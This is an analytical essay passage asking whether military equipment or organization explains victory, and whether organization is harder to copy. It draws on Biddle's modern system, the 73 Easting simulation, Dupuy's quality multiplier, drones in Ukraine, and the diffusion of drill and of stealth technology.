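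The two cases suggest that the equipment limited what a force could do, but how much of that potential it used depended on its organization. Guilmartin similarly thinks that sensors and communications became at least ten times more capable between the world wars, but that the most important change was in how armed forces used them.

### Were the cases chosen to fit?

Writers often use these examples because the results were striking, which is a reason for caution. According to Landau, Lindsay called the Battle of Britain "an obvious choice" partly because it had a successful outcome. Grossman thinks his four cases differ too much to compare, and only the British one sets two opposing organizations side by side. A historian who looked for well-organized forces that lost might find many.

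The outcome of the battle also had other causes. The Office of Net Assessment thinks that German attacks on British airfields might have defeated the Royal Air Force if the Germans had not switched to bombing London in September 1940. Guilmartin mentions that some writers credit the victory to 100-octane fuel, which gave British fighters a boost that German ones lacked. That would be an advantage in equipment under any definition. *Deflating British Radar Myths of World War II* treats radar's pivotal role in the battle as one of three myths.

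The comparison between British and German radar is also weak because the Germans were the attackers in the summer of 1940. Radar stations on their side of the Channel could not help bombers over England the way Chain Home helped the defenders, so a German filter room would not have won them the battle. Germany's own air defense provides better evidence, but even there the two sides' equipment, apart from the radar sets, was unequal. Britain had telephone lines that could carry the reports quickly and Germany did not, so part of Britain's organizational advantage came from better equipment.

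The night raids show that organization could not make up for missing equipment. When the Germans began bombing mainly at night, Fighter Command still had the same filter room and experienced controllers, but its fighters could not see their targets. During a raid on Birmingham in mid-November 1940, the British had 100 aircraft in the air, and the only German loss was an accident. In January 1941 they flew 198 sorties for every bomber they shot down. Then they introduced a ground radar that could guide a single fighter to a single bomber, better radar in the aircraft, and new methods of control to go with them, and the number of sorties per bomber shot down fell to 47. The British shot down 435 night raiders in 1941, 357 of them from April onward. Since the new sets and methods came into use together, we cannot tell from these figures how much each contributed.

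Comparisons within one country are more convincing, because they hold more things constant. The British Army had its own radar for aiming anti-aircraft guns in 1940, but nobody had worked out how to connect the radar to the guns, so crews had to improvise links in the first month of the battle. The physicist Patrick Blackett and his colleagues later devised a way to plot the readings and smooth them into an average track that the gunners could use. So the country that built the Dowding system made the same mistake with radar that the Germans made, in the same summer. (The gun radar was also crude and gave no reading of elevation at all, so better organization could have done only so much.)

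The day after Britain declared war, British bombers attacked the port of Wilhelmshaven. German radar detected them, but the defenders reacted so slowly that their fighters were only taking off as the bombers headed home. When the British returned on 18 December 1939, the Germans acted on the warning from their Freya radar sets, and only 10 of the 24 bombers got home. The Germans still had no filter room, so a single district with good radar and alert pilots could manage without one against a small daylight raid.

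## Can the shares of equipment and organization in a victory be measured?

To measure how much equipment and organization each contributed to a victory, a historian would have to compare four versions of the same war: one with neither improvement, one with only the new equipment, one with only the new organization, and one with both. Only one of these happened, so researchers have used substitutes, such as battles in which rival explanations predict different results, statistics on hundreds of battles, and a computer simulation that refought one battle under changed conditions. Even all four results might not be enough, because the extra gain from combining two improvements, as with the new gun and the new drill in the first section, belongs to neither alone.

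### Dividing seven points

Suppose an army with neither improvement scores 1 on some measure of fighting power. New equipment alone would raise its score to 2, new organization alone would raise it to 3, and both together would raise it to 8, a gain of 7 points. If we add the equipment first, it contributes 1 point and organization contributes 6. If we add the organization first, it contributes 2 points and equipment contributes 5. Equipment's share of the gain is therefore either 14 percent or 71 percent, depending on the order. Finding out which the army actually adopted first would not help, because an army that adopted them in the opposite order would end up with the same score.

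Averaging the two orders gives equipment 3 points and organization 4, because it assigns each half of the 4 points that come from their combination. Economists sometimes divide a joint profit among partners this way, which may be fair, but the average does not show how much of the victory equipment or organization caused.

Shares make more sense if each improvement multiplies the army's power by a fixed factor. Suppose equipment and organization together gave a score of 6 instead of 8. Equipment would then double the score with or without the new organization, and organization would triple it with or without the new equipment. The two would still be complementary, since together they would add 5 points while their separate gains add up to only 3, but each would have a single measurable effect. With a score of 8 this fails too, because equipment multiplies the score by 2 in the old army and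 by about 2.7 in the reorganized one. So anyone who reports a single number for the effect of equipment or organization is assuming, often without saying so, that the number would be the same in a different army.

### Biddle's modern system

In *Military Power* (2004), the American political scientist Stephen Biddle tried to determine what wins battles. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), he sorted existing theories by whether they emphasized numbers, technology or force employment, his term for the doctrine and tactics by which an army uses its equipment in combat. He thought all of these theories were plausible but unproven.

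Biddle's own theory starts from firepower. By 1914, artillery and machine guns could kill any large body of troops that moved in the open, and later weapons mainly increased the distance at which this happened. To attack at all, an army had to expose fewer of its men for less time. Biddle calls the solution that emerged by 1918 the modern system. Soldiers use cover and concealment, and they spread out so that one shell hits fewer of them. Some fire at the defenders to keep their heads down (suppression) while others run to the next piece of cover. Small units choose their own routes, because a general cannot see each ditch and wall, and infantry, tanks and artillery protect one another. On a larger scale, a defender places troops in depth and holds reserves behind them, and an attacker thins out quiet parts of the front to concentrate at one point.

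In *Transformation*, a review of the book, Owens (2006) explains that an army that fully masters this system is partly protected from its enemy's weapons, however advanced. But the system is complicated, and an autocratic government may not want to give its junior officers so much freedom.

### Two battles that should have gone the other way

According to Owens, Biddle chose three cases that seemed to favor the rival theories, so that his own theory would gain more support if it explained them better. One popular theory held that the machine gun had given defenders the advantage and the tank had then returned it to attackers. On that theory, attackers should have failed in early 1918, when Germany had very few tanks, and done well in 1944.

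Operation Michael, a German offensive on the Somme, began on 21 March 1918. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, blames mistakes by the British Third and Fifth Armies for the breakthrough that followed, in which the Germans advanced 40 miles. It cost them about 250,000 casualties and did not destroy the Allied position. In Operation Goodwood, in July 1944, British and Canadian forces tried to break out of Normandy with a large superiority in tanks and aircraft. A German force with only 230 tanks stopped them and destroyed 500 of theirs. (Anti-tank guns did much of this, so the figures do not show that one German tank was worth two Allied ones.)

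The two battles are good evidence against the theory that the weapons of a period decide whether attackers succeed. They are weaker evidence about force employment because they differed in many other ways, such as the thick fog that hid the German infantry on the first morning in 1918. They show that equipment and numbers did not determine the result by themselves, but not how much force employment contributed.

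### Why so few Coalition soldiers died in 1991

In the third case, the Gulf War, an American-led Coalition of 795,000 troops drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in less than six weeks and lost 240 troops to enemy action. Biddle calculates this as fewer than one death per 3,000 soldiers, less than a tenth of Israel's rate in the Six-Day War of 1967. The best published forecast of Coalition deaths was too high by a factor of three, and most were too high by a factor of more than ten.

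The Dupuy Institute describes how believers in technology and believers in skill both claimed the result as proof of their view. The first group pointed to stealth aircraft, guided missiles and superior electronics, and the second to better training and dedication. Biddle argues that neither technology nor skill alone explains the result.

If the advanced American M1A1 tank explained the low losses, troops without it should have suffered more. But the two Marine divisions, which mostly had 1960s tanks without thermal sights, lost fewer tanks than the Army did. This comparison is slightly weaker evidence because the Marines estimated that most of the Iraqi armored vehicles they destroyed were empty. At the Army's training center in the Mojave Desert, units with M1A1s had also fought hundreds of mock battles against a resident force that simulated Soviet T-72 tanks, and the resident force almost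 always won. The training center held the weapons roughly constant, and skill made the difference.

Skill alone doesn't explain the Coalition's low losses in 1991 either. The Israelis in 1967 were also much better soldiers than their opponents, yet 2,250 Arab tanks destroyed about 300 of theirs. In 1991 at least 600 Iraqi tanks and 600 other armored vehicles fought back and destroyed only about 40 Coalition vehicles. If skill were the whole explanation, the gap would have to have been much larger in 1991 than in 1967, and nobody has shown that it was.

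### One tank battle, fought eight ways

On 26 February 1991, in the Battle of 73 Easting, an American cavalry regiment attacked a brigade of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, during a sandstorm. One company-sized unit of 9 tanks and 12 lighter armored vehicles destroyed 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armored vehicles in about 40 minutes. By the end of the battle the Iraqis had lost 113 armored vehicles, and their fire had destroyed one American vehicle.

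Researchers then reconstructed the battle in enough detail to rerun it on a computer with one thing changed at a time. *73 Easting Battle Replication* (Christenson and Zirkle 1992) documents the simulation, which used an Army program called Janus. Biddle used the simulation to vary two American advantages in equipment and two Iraqi mistakes.

One American advantage was the thermal sight, which detects heat and let gunners see more than 1,600 meters farther through the sandstorm than the Iraqis could. The other was control of the air, which depended on systems for disabling Iraqi air defenses. It affected the tank battle indirectly, because Iraqi crews had learned from weeks of bombing to stay out of their vehicles and run for shelter when they heard explosions.

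The Iraqis first erred by piling loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them in. On a flat desert the piles showed the Americans where to aim, and tank rounds went straight through them. Second, the forward observers never warned the main force, so many crews were outside their vehicles when the attack began. One simulation run also had the Americans make a mistake they had avoided in the real battle, attacking in small groups strung out over 30 kilometers.

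| American equipment | Iraqi mistakes | American formation | American vehicles lost, out of about 68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Both (the historical case) | Concentrated | 2 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | No warning | Concentrated | 5 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Poor positions | Concentrated | About 2 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Neither | Concentrated | Almost 50 |
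| Control of the air only | Poor positions | Concentrated | 39 |
| Control of the air only | Both | Concentrated | 16 |
| Neither | Both | Concentrated | 40 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Both | Strung out | More than 25 |

If the Iraqis had corrected only the missing warning, they would have destroyed no additional American vehicles, and if they had corrected only their positions, about 3 more. Correcting both would have destroyed almost 50 more. This is a more extreme form of the 1, 2, 3 and 8 pattern, and again there is no way to say what share of the improvement is due to digging.

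Either a badly dug position or an unmanned tank was enough to give the Americans an opening large enough to win. A properly dug position is a ramp that keeps the tank below ground until its commander sees a target and moves up to fire. If the tank is manned, American thermal sights cannot detect it at long range before it moves up, and the fight starts at a distance where both sides can see.

The value of equipment also depended on the enemy. When the Iraqis had poor positions but adequate warning, taking away the thermal sights increased American losses by about 37 vehicles. When the Iraqis had both poor positions and inadequate warning, it increased them by only 14, because many Iraqi tanks had no crew and the Americans could destroy them without long-range sights. We therefore can't measure how much the sights were worth without specifying how well the Iraqis fought.

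The simulation does not quite support the argument Owens finds in the 1996 article, that the gap in skill, and not technology as such, was the main cause of the victory. With both Iraqi mistakes in place, removing both pieces of American equipment raised losses from 2 vehicles to 40, nearly as much as correcting both mistakes did. Biddle himself writes that without the new weapons the Iraqi mistakes could not have produced such low losses.

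The simulated historical battle came close to the real one, with two American vehicles lost instead of one, but nobody can check the other runs against a real battle. The program also gave the Iraqis American-quality crews apart from the two mistakes. The run without mistakes therefore describes an excellent army with Iraqi tanks, and the real Republican Guard would have needed much more than better-dug positions to match it. When the Army ran a version in which the Iraqi tanks could not hide completely below ground, the results were closer to those in which the Iraqis corrected only one mistake. The size of the effect therefore depends a good deal on how one defines a good position.

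Biddle's contrast between skill and technology also raises a problem of definition, because skill in his sense is not the same as organization. A chain of observers who report by radio is organization, but the American gunners' marksmanship, which let them hit with 85 percent of their shots, is know-how in operating a weapon. That know-how belongs with equipment even under the narrow definition of technology, so some of what Biddle credits to skill would count as technology.

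### From one battle to hundreds

Researchers often compare battles by the loss-exchange ratio, the number of casualties a side suffers divided by the number it inflicts. The United States had a ratio below 0.03 in the Gulf War, while the Soviet Union had one above 5 in the Winter War against Finland. Both countries won, so the ratio measures how well an army fights separately from whether it wins.

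The best-known battle data come from an organization founded by Trevor Dupuy, an American officer and historian. They are not a random sample. The version that Biddle corrected and used has 381 battles from only 18 of the 46 wars between states in the twentieth century, and 85 percent of the battles involve the United States, Israel or Germany. *Improving studies of war outcomes and termination* (Cho, 2014) reports that the data have been criticized for selection bias, inaccuracy and vague coding rules, and offers a new set of 568 twentieth-century battles.

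Owens writes that Biddle's theory did better than its rivals in the statistics as well. But the data don't include a measure of how closely each army followed the modern system, so a test has to rely on indirect predictions. One is that results should vary more as weapons improve, because skilled armies can avoid most of the harm and unskilled ones can't. That pattern fits the theory but also other explanations. Other researchers have used versions of the same data to argue that democracies fight better, and that richer economies do.

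Ryan Grauer and Michael Horowitz addressed this problem in *What Determines Military Victory?* (2012) by coding whether each side had used the modern system in a decisive battle, across a wider set of wars. They found that its use was associated with victory. This is better evidence than Biddle's statistics because it measures use of the modern system directly. Its weaknesses are that they chose the decisive battles knowing how the wars had ended, and recorded only who won, not how heavy the losses were. China won the battle near the Vietnamese border that ended its 1979 invasion, but suffered so much that it gave up any idea of advancing on Hanoi. Testing whether the modern system predicts victory also can't show what fraction of a victory it caused.

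Horowitz had already discussed the theory in a 2005 *Journal of Strategic Studies* roundtable on Biddle's book. Horowitz and Rosen (2005), in *Evolution or Revolution?*, called it a major contribution, partly because political scientists constantly use the idea of power but seldom study where it comes from. Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of strategy, titled his contribution *A Theory of Battle or a Theory of War?*, which points to the most important objection. Owens makes a similar one when he notes that many military historians think the German army fought better than its opponents in both world wars. Germany still lost both, because the Allies had more resources and Germany made bad strategic choices. This matters a lot for the study of conquest, because even a perfect measure of what wins battles would leave out part of what the Mongols did, which was to win wars and then hold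 the territory.

### What is inside Dupuy's multiplier?

Dupuy wanted to reduce fighting quality to a number. He first estimated each side's combat power from its troops and weapons, adjusted for things like terrain, weather and whether it was attacking. He then scored the actual outcome for each side, using casualties, ground gained and whether it had achieved its mission. He divided the ratio of the two sides' scores by the ratio of their estimated combat power.

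Suppose a German force has an estimated combat power of 80 and an American force has 100. The expected ratio is 80 ÷ 100, or 0.8. If the battle is nearly a draw and the actual ratio is 0.96, the German multiplier is 0.96 ÷ 0.8, or 1.2. So the Germans fought as if they had 20 percent more strength than their troops and weapons implied. Dupuy found that the German army had roughly this advantage over the British and Americans in the Second World War.

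The 1.2 is a residual, meaning what remains after the model has accounted for the factors it includes. Dupuy attributed it to leadership, training, experience, morale and similar qualities, but it would also contain any errors in the model. If he had undervalued German machine guns, part of their effect would be counted as an advantage in organization. The calculation cannot reveal this because it infers the army's quality from the outcome of the battle. To be useful as an explanation, the multiplier would have to predict other battles, or separate measurements of training and leadership would have to account for it.

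Dupuy's formula also multiplies quality by equipment, so it assumes that better troops increase the effect of any weapon by the same percentage. His own reading of history seems to contradict this. The Dupuy Institute quotes him as saying that only six important tactical systems, including the Mongol system of around 1200, clearly matched weapons to tactics and won decisively with few losses. If that match was so rare and valuable, the same bow was more effective in Chinggis Khan's army than in others, and a constant multiplier would not show why.

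### Management in factories

Economists have the same kind of residual, which they call total factor productivity. It is the difference in output that remains after they account for a firm's workers and machines. Unlike military historians, they can ask people at the firm how it is run.

In *Management as a Technology?* (2016), Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen used interviews with managers at more than 11,000 firms in 34 countries to score practices such as tracking production, setting targets and rewarding good workers. They compared two models. In one, management behaves like a technology, so more of it improves any firm, and firms build it up through investment, as they do machinery. In the other, management is a matter of design, and the best style depends on the firm's circumstances.

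If management is a technology, better-managed firms should perform better, firms facing more competition should be better managed, and management scores should rise on average as firms age. The data supported all three predictions. The researchers also found that good management wears out faster than machines, which makes it more like an army's training than its tanks. They estimated that management accounts for about 30 percent of the differences in productivity, both between countries and between firms in the same country.

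That is as close as anyone has come to measuring organization's share in a result. But it rests on the assumption that better management raises output by the same percentage whatever else the firm has, and a single share exists only if that is true. If good management raises output by a larger percentage in a factory with modern machines, 30 percent would be an average over many different situations. The researchers also chose practices they expected to help nearly every firm, so it is less surprising that using more of them turned out to be better.

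The two models correspond to two views of armies. Biddle's modern system is close to a technology in this sense, since he thinks any army that masters it will fight better. The central control Lindsay describes, which suited British air defense in 1940, is closer to a design, because it would have failed against a less predictable problem. Some ways of organizing an army may be like technologies and others like designs.

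### Can any of this reach the Mongols?

Almost all the battle data come from the twentieth century. The modern system is a response to machine guns and artillery, so Biddle's results do not show that force employment mattered equally in the thirteenth century. Reliable casualty figures from that period hardly exist, and chroniclers exaggerated freely.

The Seshat databank, built by Peter Turchin and many colleagues, records traits of past societies over nearly 10,000 years, such as iron weapons, horse riding, levels of officials and size of territory. In *Rise of the War Machines* (2021), its researchers found that world population, contact between regions, and enabling advances such as ironworking and riding predicted improvements in military equipment. The size of a state and the sophistication of its government made little difference.

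*Disentangling the Evolutionary Drivers of Social Complexity* (Turchin et al., 2022) looked at the opposite direction, testing 17 possible causes of larger and more complex societies. The best-supported explanation combined more productive farming with new military technology, above all iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BCE. Together, the two studies suggest that over many centuries better equipment led to more elaborate organization more than the other way round. That favors Van Creveld's view that technology shapes how armies organize.

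The Seshat databank compares societies, not opponents in a war. It can record that a society had cavalry, but not whether its riders obeyed orders. It also counts the number of ranks in an army as part of social complexity, so military organization is something to explain rather than a rival cause. Since both the Mongols and the Jin dynasty had horsemen, iron weapons and decimal units, they would look much alike in these respects. So Seshat can help explain why large armies with officers became common, but not why Chinggis Khan's army beat another army.

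### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is a test of whether new equipment can make the modern system obsolete. Urchick (2017), in *Advanced ISR sensors and their impact on 'Military Power'*, predicted that swarms of cheap reconnaissance drones might destroy the system's central principle by making hiding impossible. He expected armies to respond by putting more soldiers inside armored vehicles with new defenses against missiles.

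Biddle replied to such claims in *Back in the Trenches* (2023), arguing that results in Ukraine still varied with how each side fought, even though both used much the same new weapons. Ukrainian troops broke through thin Russian defenses near Kharkiv in 2022, but in 2023 they made little progress against deep, well-prepared defenses in the south. But much of the drone war came later, so this evidence is becoming dated.

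For the later period, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025) that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. They also reported that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers into the target through a video link, failed to reach it. The failure rate depended on the part of the front and the pilots' skill, and drones worked better when units combined them with artillery.

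Urchick was right that drones would make movement far more dangerous, but armor did not protect troops as he expected. Cheap drones destroyed many armored vehicles, and infantry often advanced on foot in groups of a few men. They dispersed more than Biddle described, so dispersion became a more important part of the modern system as concealment, another part, became harder.

We cannot calculate equipment's share from the Ukrainian figures either. Drones caused most of the damage, but the number that hit depended on pilots, electronic jamming and cooperation with the artillery. Ukraine also created a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems in 2024, while drone production was growing quickly. We therefore cannot separate the effect of more drones from that of better-organized drone units by counting destroyed vehicles.

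## Is organization harder to copy than equipment?

An advantage in war lasts only until opponents acquire it, so a modest lead that nobody can copy may be more useful than a big one that spreads within a few years. Many writers assume that weapons spread more easily than ways of fighting. Krepinevich relies on this assumption when he blames poor organization, rather than a lack of technology, for armies that fell behind. If he is right, an army that leads in organization should keep its lead longer than one with better guns.

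### Corn, vaccines and office charts

Nelson, who divided technologies into physical and social ones, gives a general reason to expect organization to be harder to copy than equipment. A method has to be routine enough to stay the same as it spreads, and people have to be able to tell whether it worked. He argues that physical technologies usually do better on both counts, because people can specify them in detail, reproduce them reliably and test them on a small scale before paying for the full version. Reliable tests also help scientists work out why a method succeeds, which makes the next improvement easier to find.

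He compares two physical technologies with two social ones. American farmers could first buy hybrid corn in the 1920s. Everyone agreed that a better seed was one that made more profit. Experiment stations grew the new seeds in test plots, and a farmer who followed their instructions could expect similar results. A neighbor's success with the same brand was also good evidence. A seed bred for one region often did badly in another, but breeders knew how to make new hybrids for new soils, and by the 1950s virtually all corn growers used them.

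The polio vaccine had an even clearer test, whether it reduced polio cases without causing serious side effects. By 1949, researchers had identified the three viruses responsible, and a few years later a large double-blind trial showed that Jonas Salk's killed-virus vaccine worked. Albert Sabin then made an oral vaccine from weakened live virus, which probably protected people for longer. It soon replaced Salk's in most countries.

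Quality circles, Nelson's first example of a social technology, were small groups of workers who met regularly to discuss how current practices affected product quality. American firms adopted them in the early 1980s, when Japanese competitors were beating them and many people credited Japanese management. But each firm ran its circles differently, and there was no agreed way to measure the results. Almost all the statistical studies found no significant effect, and interest faded after the middle of the decade. The economist Sidney Winter thinks the wider quality movement helped firms, though nobody can say how much.

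The multi-division firm, in which a head office supervises separate divisions, is still the standard way to organize a large, diversified business. Yet nobody can run a controlled experiment on it, companies set it up differently, and many changed their version over time. In 2003, Nelson knew of no serious research showing that it had become significantly more efficient in fifty years.

Nelson's comparison rests on only four cases, which he chose himself. Two of them, a seed and a vaccine, are about as easy to specify as a physical technology can be. The comparison might well have come out the other way if he had used a stealth fighter instead of the seed and a musket drill instead of the quality circle. Nelson claims only that the difference holds on average, and he mentions that progress against breast and prostate cancer has been slow because it takes years to learn whether a treatment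 saves lives. That problem has little to do with whether the treatment is physical.

The multi-division firm is also an awkward case for using Nelson's argument to show that organization is hard to copy. Hundreds of companies copied it without good evidence that it worked, though they found it hard to measure and improve. Corn growers, by contrast, never learned to make hybrid seed. They bought it, as an army might buy rifles abroad, and such an army can lose its supply if the seller stops selling.

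### The price of an innovation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that to adopt a military innovation, a state needs enough money to buy or build the equipment and an organization that can change how it recruits, trains or operates. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare call the two factors financial intensity, meaning the cost per unit of the technology, and organizational capital. Expensive innovations favor rich states, while those that require major changes in doctrine can favor smaller forces, because big established ones find it harder to change. A state that cannot adopt an innovation may look for a cheap way to counter it or ally itself with a state that has it.

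His four main cases combine cost and organizational change in different ways. Carrier warfare demanded a great deal of both. In a review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, the retired naval officer Albert Chavez describes a gap after the Second World War between the spread of aircraft carriers and the spread of carrier warfare. Most countries preferred submarines and anti-ship missiles, which threaten carriers at a much lower price. This fits the theory, but because both demands were high, we can't tell whether the cost or the organizational change put them off.

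Nuclear weapons are more useful for separating the two factors. They cost a great deal to develop but require little change in how an armed force works, and even a crude bomb makes an otherwise ineffective military enormously powerful. They still spread slowly, which Horowitz attributes to the expense and to the many states that could have built a bomb but relied on an alliance with the United States instead. He expects the cost to fall as information spreads and more scientists gain experience. A state can also spread its spending over many years, which it cannot do with a carrier. In this case, equipment was hard to acquire for reasons that had little to do with organization.

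In the naval arms race before the First World War, already having a large fleet was partly a burden. Britain's *Dreadnought* of 1906 had the firepower of two or three earlier battleships and made all of them obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany was weaker at first, but fewer of its ships had become obsolete, so it gained on Britain.

Suicide attacks cost little money but are hard for an organization to adopt, because it must find people willing to kill themselves for its purposes and it loses some of its experienced members. Horowitz argues that long-established groups with many layers of decision-making found the tactic hardest to accept. The Provisional Irish Republican Army and the Basque group ETA never adopted it, but al-Qaeda did. In Horowitz's statistical analysis of 233 groups, the more recently founded ones were more likely to adopt it.

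The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli doubt that this result measures flexibility. In *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015), they point out that Horowitz calculated each group's age by counting back from 2006, whether or not the group still existed. A group active only in 1983 therefore has an age of 23, and one active only in 2005 has an age of 1. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide attacks, 18 formed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Those groups may have chosen the tactic because they had just seen it used, or because the war that followed gave them a reason to, rather than because young groups are flexible.

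The Gillis also object that Horowitz treats every group that did not adopt suicide attacks as unable to. They added a measure of how many armored vehicles each group's enemy had, reasoning that groups facing well-protected armies have more reason to use suicide attacks. With this measure included, Horowitz's age variable was no longer statistically significant in seven of their nine models. Horowitz replied that suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as police stations, so we can infer little about their motives from the number of tanks. That seems a fair criticism of the measure, but it doesn't answer the main objection that a group may be able to adopt a tactic and decide against it. Similarly, France in the 1930s could have massed its tanks but chose not to.

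### The drill book

Infantry drill is a difficult case for the view that organization is hard to copy. The Dutch partly copied their musket line of the 1590s from ancient drill. William Louis of Nassau sketched the line's rotating ranks in a 1594 letter to his cousin, the Dutch commander Maurice of Nassau, after reading a description of ancient drill by Aelian, a Greek writer of the second century AD. The army Aelian described had been gone for well over a thousand years, so no one in the 1590s could have seen it train.

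The Dutch then wrote down their own version in a manual by the artist Jacob de Gheyn, published in 1607. It divided the handling of a musket into 43 postures, each with its own engraving and word of command. Translations followed, and German princes hired instructors who had learned the Dutch system. In 1616 William Louis's brother John opened a military academy at Siegen, in western Germany. A drill meets Nelson's conditions almost as well as a vaccine does. It is standard, any officer can teach it to a new company, and he can see on a parade ground whether the men reload in time, without waiting for a battle.

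Historians long regarded volley fire as one of the European innovations that let Europe dominate the rest of the world. Noordam (2023), in *Chinese volley fire and metanarratives of world history*, describes recent and compelling evidence that other civilizations used it too, most notably China. The Chinese general Qi Jiguang described volley fire with the arquebus, an early shoulder gun, by 1560, about thirty years before the Dutch took it up. His methods were part of a drill tradition dating to the Tang dynasty. Inkstick's *Drilling Down*, an article on Noordam's research, mentions a reloading song that an officer recorded while fighting pirates in southern China. A song can teach the steps in order, much as de Gheyn's engravings did, and soldiers who cannot read can still learn it.

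If drill had stayed European for centuries while guns spread everywhere, that would have been good evidence that organization is harder to copy than equipment. Qi's writings remove most of that evidence for East Asia. But they are not evidence that drill is easy to copy, since the Chinese and the Dutch seem to have developed it separately.

Korea copied foreign military organization after Japan invaded in 1592 with large numbers of musketeers, starting a war that lasted until 1598. Andrade, Kang and Cooper (2014), in *A Korean Military Revolution*, argue that drill and muskets were central to the reforms that followed, and describe the Korean army as a meeting point of Chinese, Japanese and Dutch influences. The reformers modeled their new units on Qi Jiguang's. Korean gunsmiths also began to forge iron muskets that were not exact copies of the Japanese ones but burst less often than earlier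 Korean guns. Kang Hyeok Hweon had already concluded in his Emory University thesis, *Big Heads, Bird Guns and Gunpowder Bellicosity*, that the reforms produced professional firearms units and new tactics during the seventeenth century. So Korea seems to have acquired the drill about as readily as the gun. Conditions were unusually favorable, because educated Koreans could read Qi's manuals, which were in classical Chinese, and the invasion had given the court a very strong reason to change.

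The historian Tonio Andrade still allows that European methods made some difference. He writes that the usual argument about Europe's military revolution, which emphasizes rotating musketeers, ships of the line and fortresses built to resist artillery, is "about half right" for East Asia. In *An Accelerating Divergence* (Andrade 2011), he treats Europe's changes as part of a wider Eurasian story that includes a Chinese military revolution in the 1300s.

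Indian rulers acquired European drill by hiring officers to teach it. From the 1780s the Maratha ruler Mahadji Sindhia employed Benoît de Boigne, an officer from Savoy, who raised infantry battalions that fought in the European manner. When the British attacked Sindhia's successor in 1803, these troops fought hard, and Arthur Wellesley won the battle of Assaye only after heavy losses. But many of the European officers had left by then, some because the British had offered terms to officers who left. Ranjit Singh, who ruled the Sikh kingdom in Punjab, hired two of Napoleon's former officers in 1822, and in 1845 the army they had helped to train came close to beating the British at Ferozeshah.

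Indian infantry clearly learned to drill within a few years, but Sindhia had not acquired a supply of officers who would stay when he went to war with Britain. The Sikh army had a different weakness, since the court that controlled it fell into violent disputes after Ranjit Singh died in 1839. Learning to drill did not address either problem. We cannot tell from these wars how much the problems mattered, because the British also had more money and could bring in troops from elsewhere.

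### Copying a battleship and copying a stealth fighter

The claim that equipment is easy to copy also has exceptions. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) quote Goldman's remark that "Hardware is often easy to acquire" and a similar one by Horowitz. Gilli and Gilli think this was true a century ago but is now false for the most advanced weapons.

Their first reason is complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Three hundred parts form about 45,000 pairs, and 300,000 parts form about 45 billion. Most pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to find the ones that do. A country copying the design therefore needs what the Gillis call absorptive capacity, meaning the laboratories, test facilities, skilled workers and past experience needed to use someone else's design. In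 the Cold War, Soviet spies learned how the Americans made quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them.

Their second reason is that nobody can write down everything the designers know. An engineer with thirty years of experience may see that one design will be easier to manufacture than another but be unable to explain why. The knowledge is also spread over many people. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, the first American stealth aircraft, while more than 6,000 worked on the later F-35, so a defector could take only a small part of it.

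The Gillis compare Germany's imitation of the *Dreadnought* with China's imitation of the F-22, an American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships, and its navy ignored early intelligence about the new British design. It still caught up within three to five years. At the battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets. German fire started very well but got worse during the day, while British fire improved. The Gillis attribute this shift to better British drill and experience, though damage to the German ships may explain some of it.

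China had extensive help in building a stealth fighter. Its hackers took some fifty terabytes of data that included designs of American stealth fighters. It obtained an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia, and Russian experts taught its workers to assemble fighters. Yet its own stealth fighter, the J-20, took about twenty years to enter service, roughly as long as the F-22, and the Gillis judged it still inferior. Its engines were the worst problem, even though China spent some $22 billion on engine development between 2010 and 2015.

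Some of this evidence is thin. The J-20's performance is secret, so the Gillis rely on anonymous sources and analysts' inferences from the aircraft's shape. They also say that copying saved China 14 to 20 percent of the cost of each aircraft, but the prices they quote, $100–120 million against $143 million, imply a saving of 16 to 30 percent. Their evidence stops in 2018 and early 2019, so it misses any progress China has made since. *Why China Has Already Caught Up With the United States* (Sims, Lee and Lee 2025) is more recent, but it is about measures of national power, not whether a country can reproduce a particular weapon.

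Robert Farley, an expert on military technology, objected to comparing the *Dreadnought* with stealth. According to The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), the *Dreadnought* combined existing technologies, whereas stealth came out of cutting-edge research. Precision-guided munitions, which also combine existing parts, would be a fairer modern equivalent, and China seems to have mastered them better than stealth. The Gillis replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that the science behind stealth dates to the nineteenth century and that very few countries have managed to use it. Farley's point still limits their conclusion to some modern weapons. It also means equipment varies a great deal in how easily others can copy it, even within one country and one decade.

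Their best evidence, I think, is that the United States struggled to reproduce one of its own materials. American factories had made a material for nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank, in the 1980s. When Americans tried to make it again, in the 1990s and in 2005, few records survived and almost all of the experienced staff had gone. It took ten years and more than $90 million to succeed, even though they had the same country's industry and no enemy was trying to keep the secret.

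### Rules on paper and skill in people

Codified knowledge is knowledge that people can write down as rules, drawings or instructions. Tacit knowledge comes from practice and cannot be fully explained, so others usually have to learn it by working alongside people who have it. Equipment and organization both involve both kinds.

| | Mostly codified | Mostly tacit |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Polio vaccine, battleships around 1910 | Stealth fighters, Fogbank |
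| Organization | Musket drill, the assembly line | Quality circles, carrier warfare |

Gilli and Gilli describe how writers set out the principles of the assembly line in books and articles from the 1910s, and how the Ford Motor Company let them publish any part of its practice. Other industries then adopted the assembly line. This way of dividing work was easier to copy than a fighter aircraft, even when the copying was backed by espionage on a huge scale.

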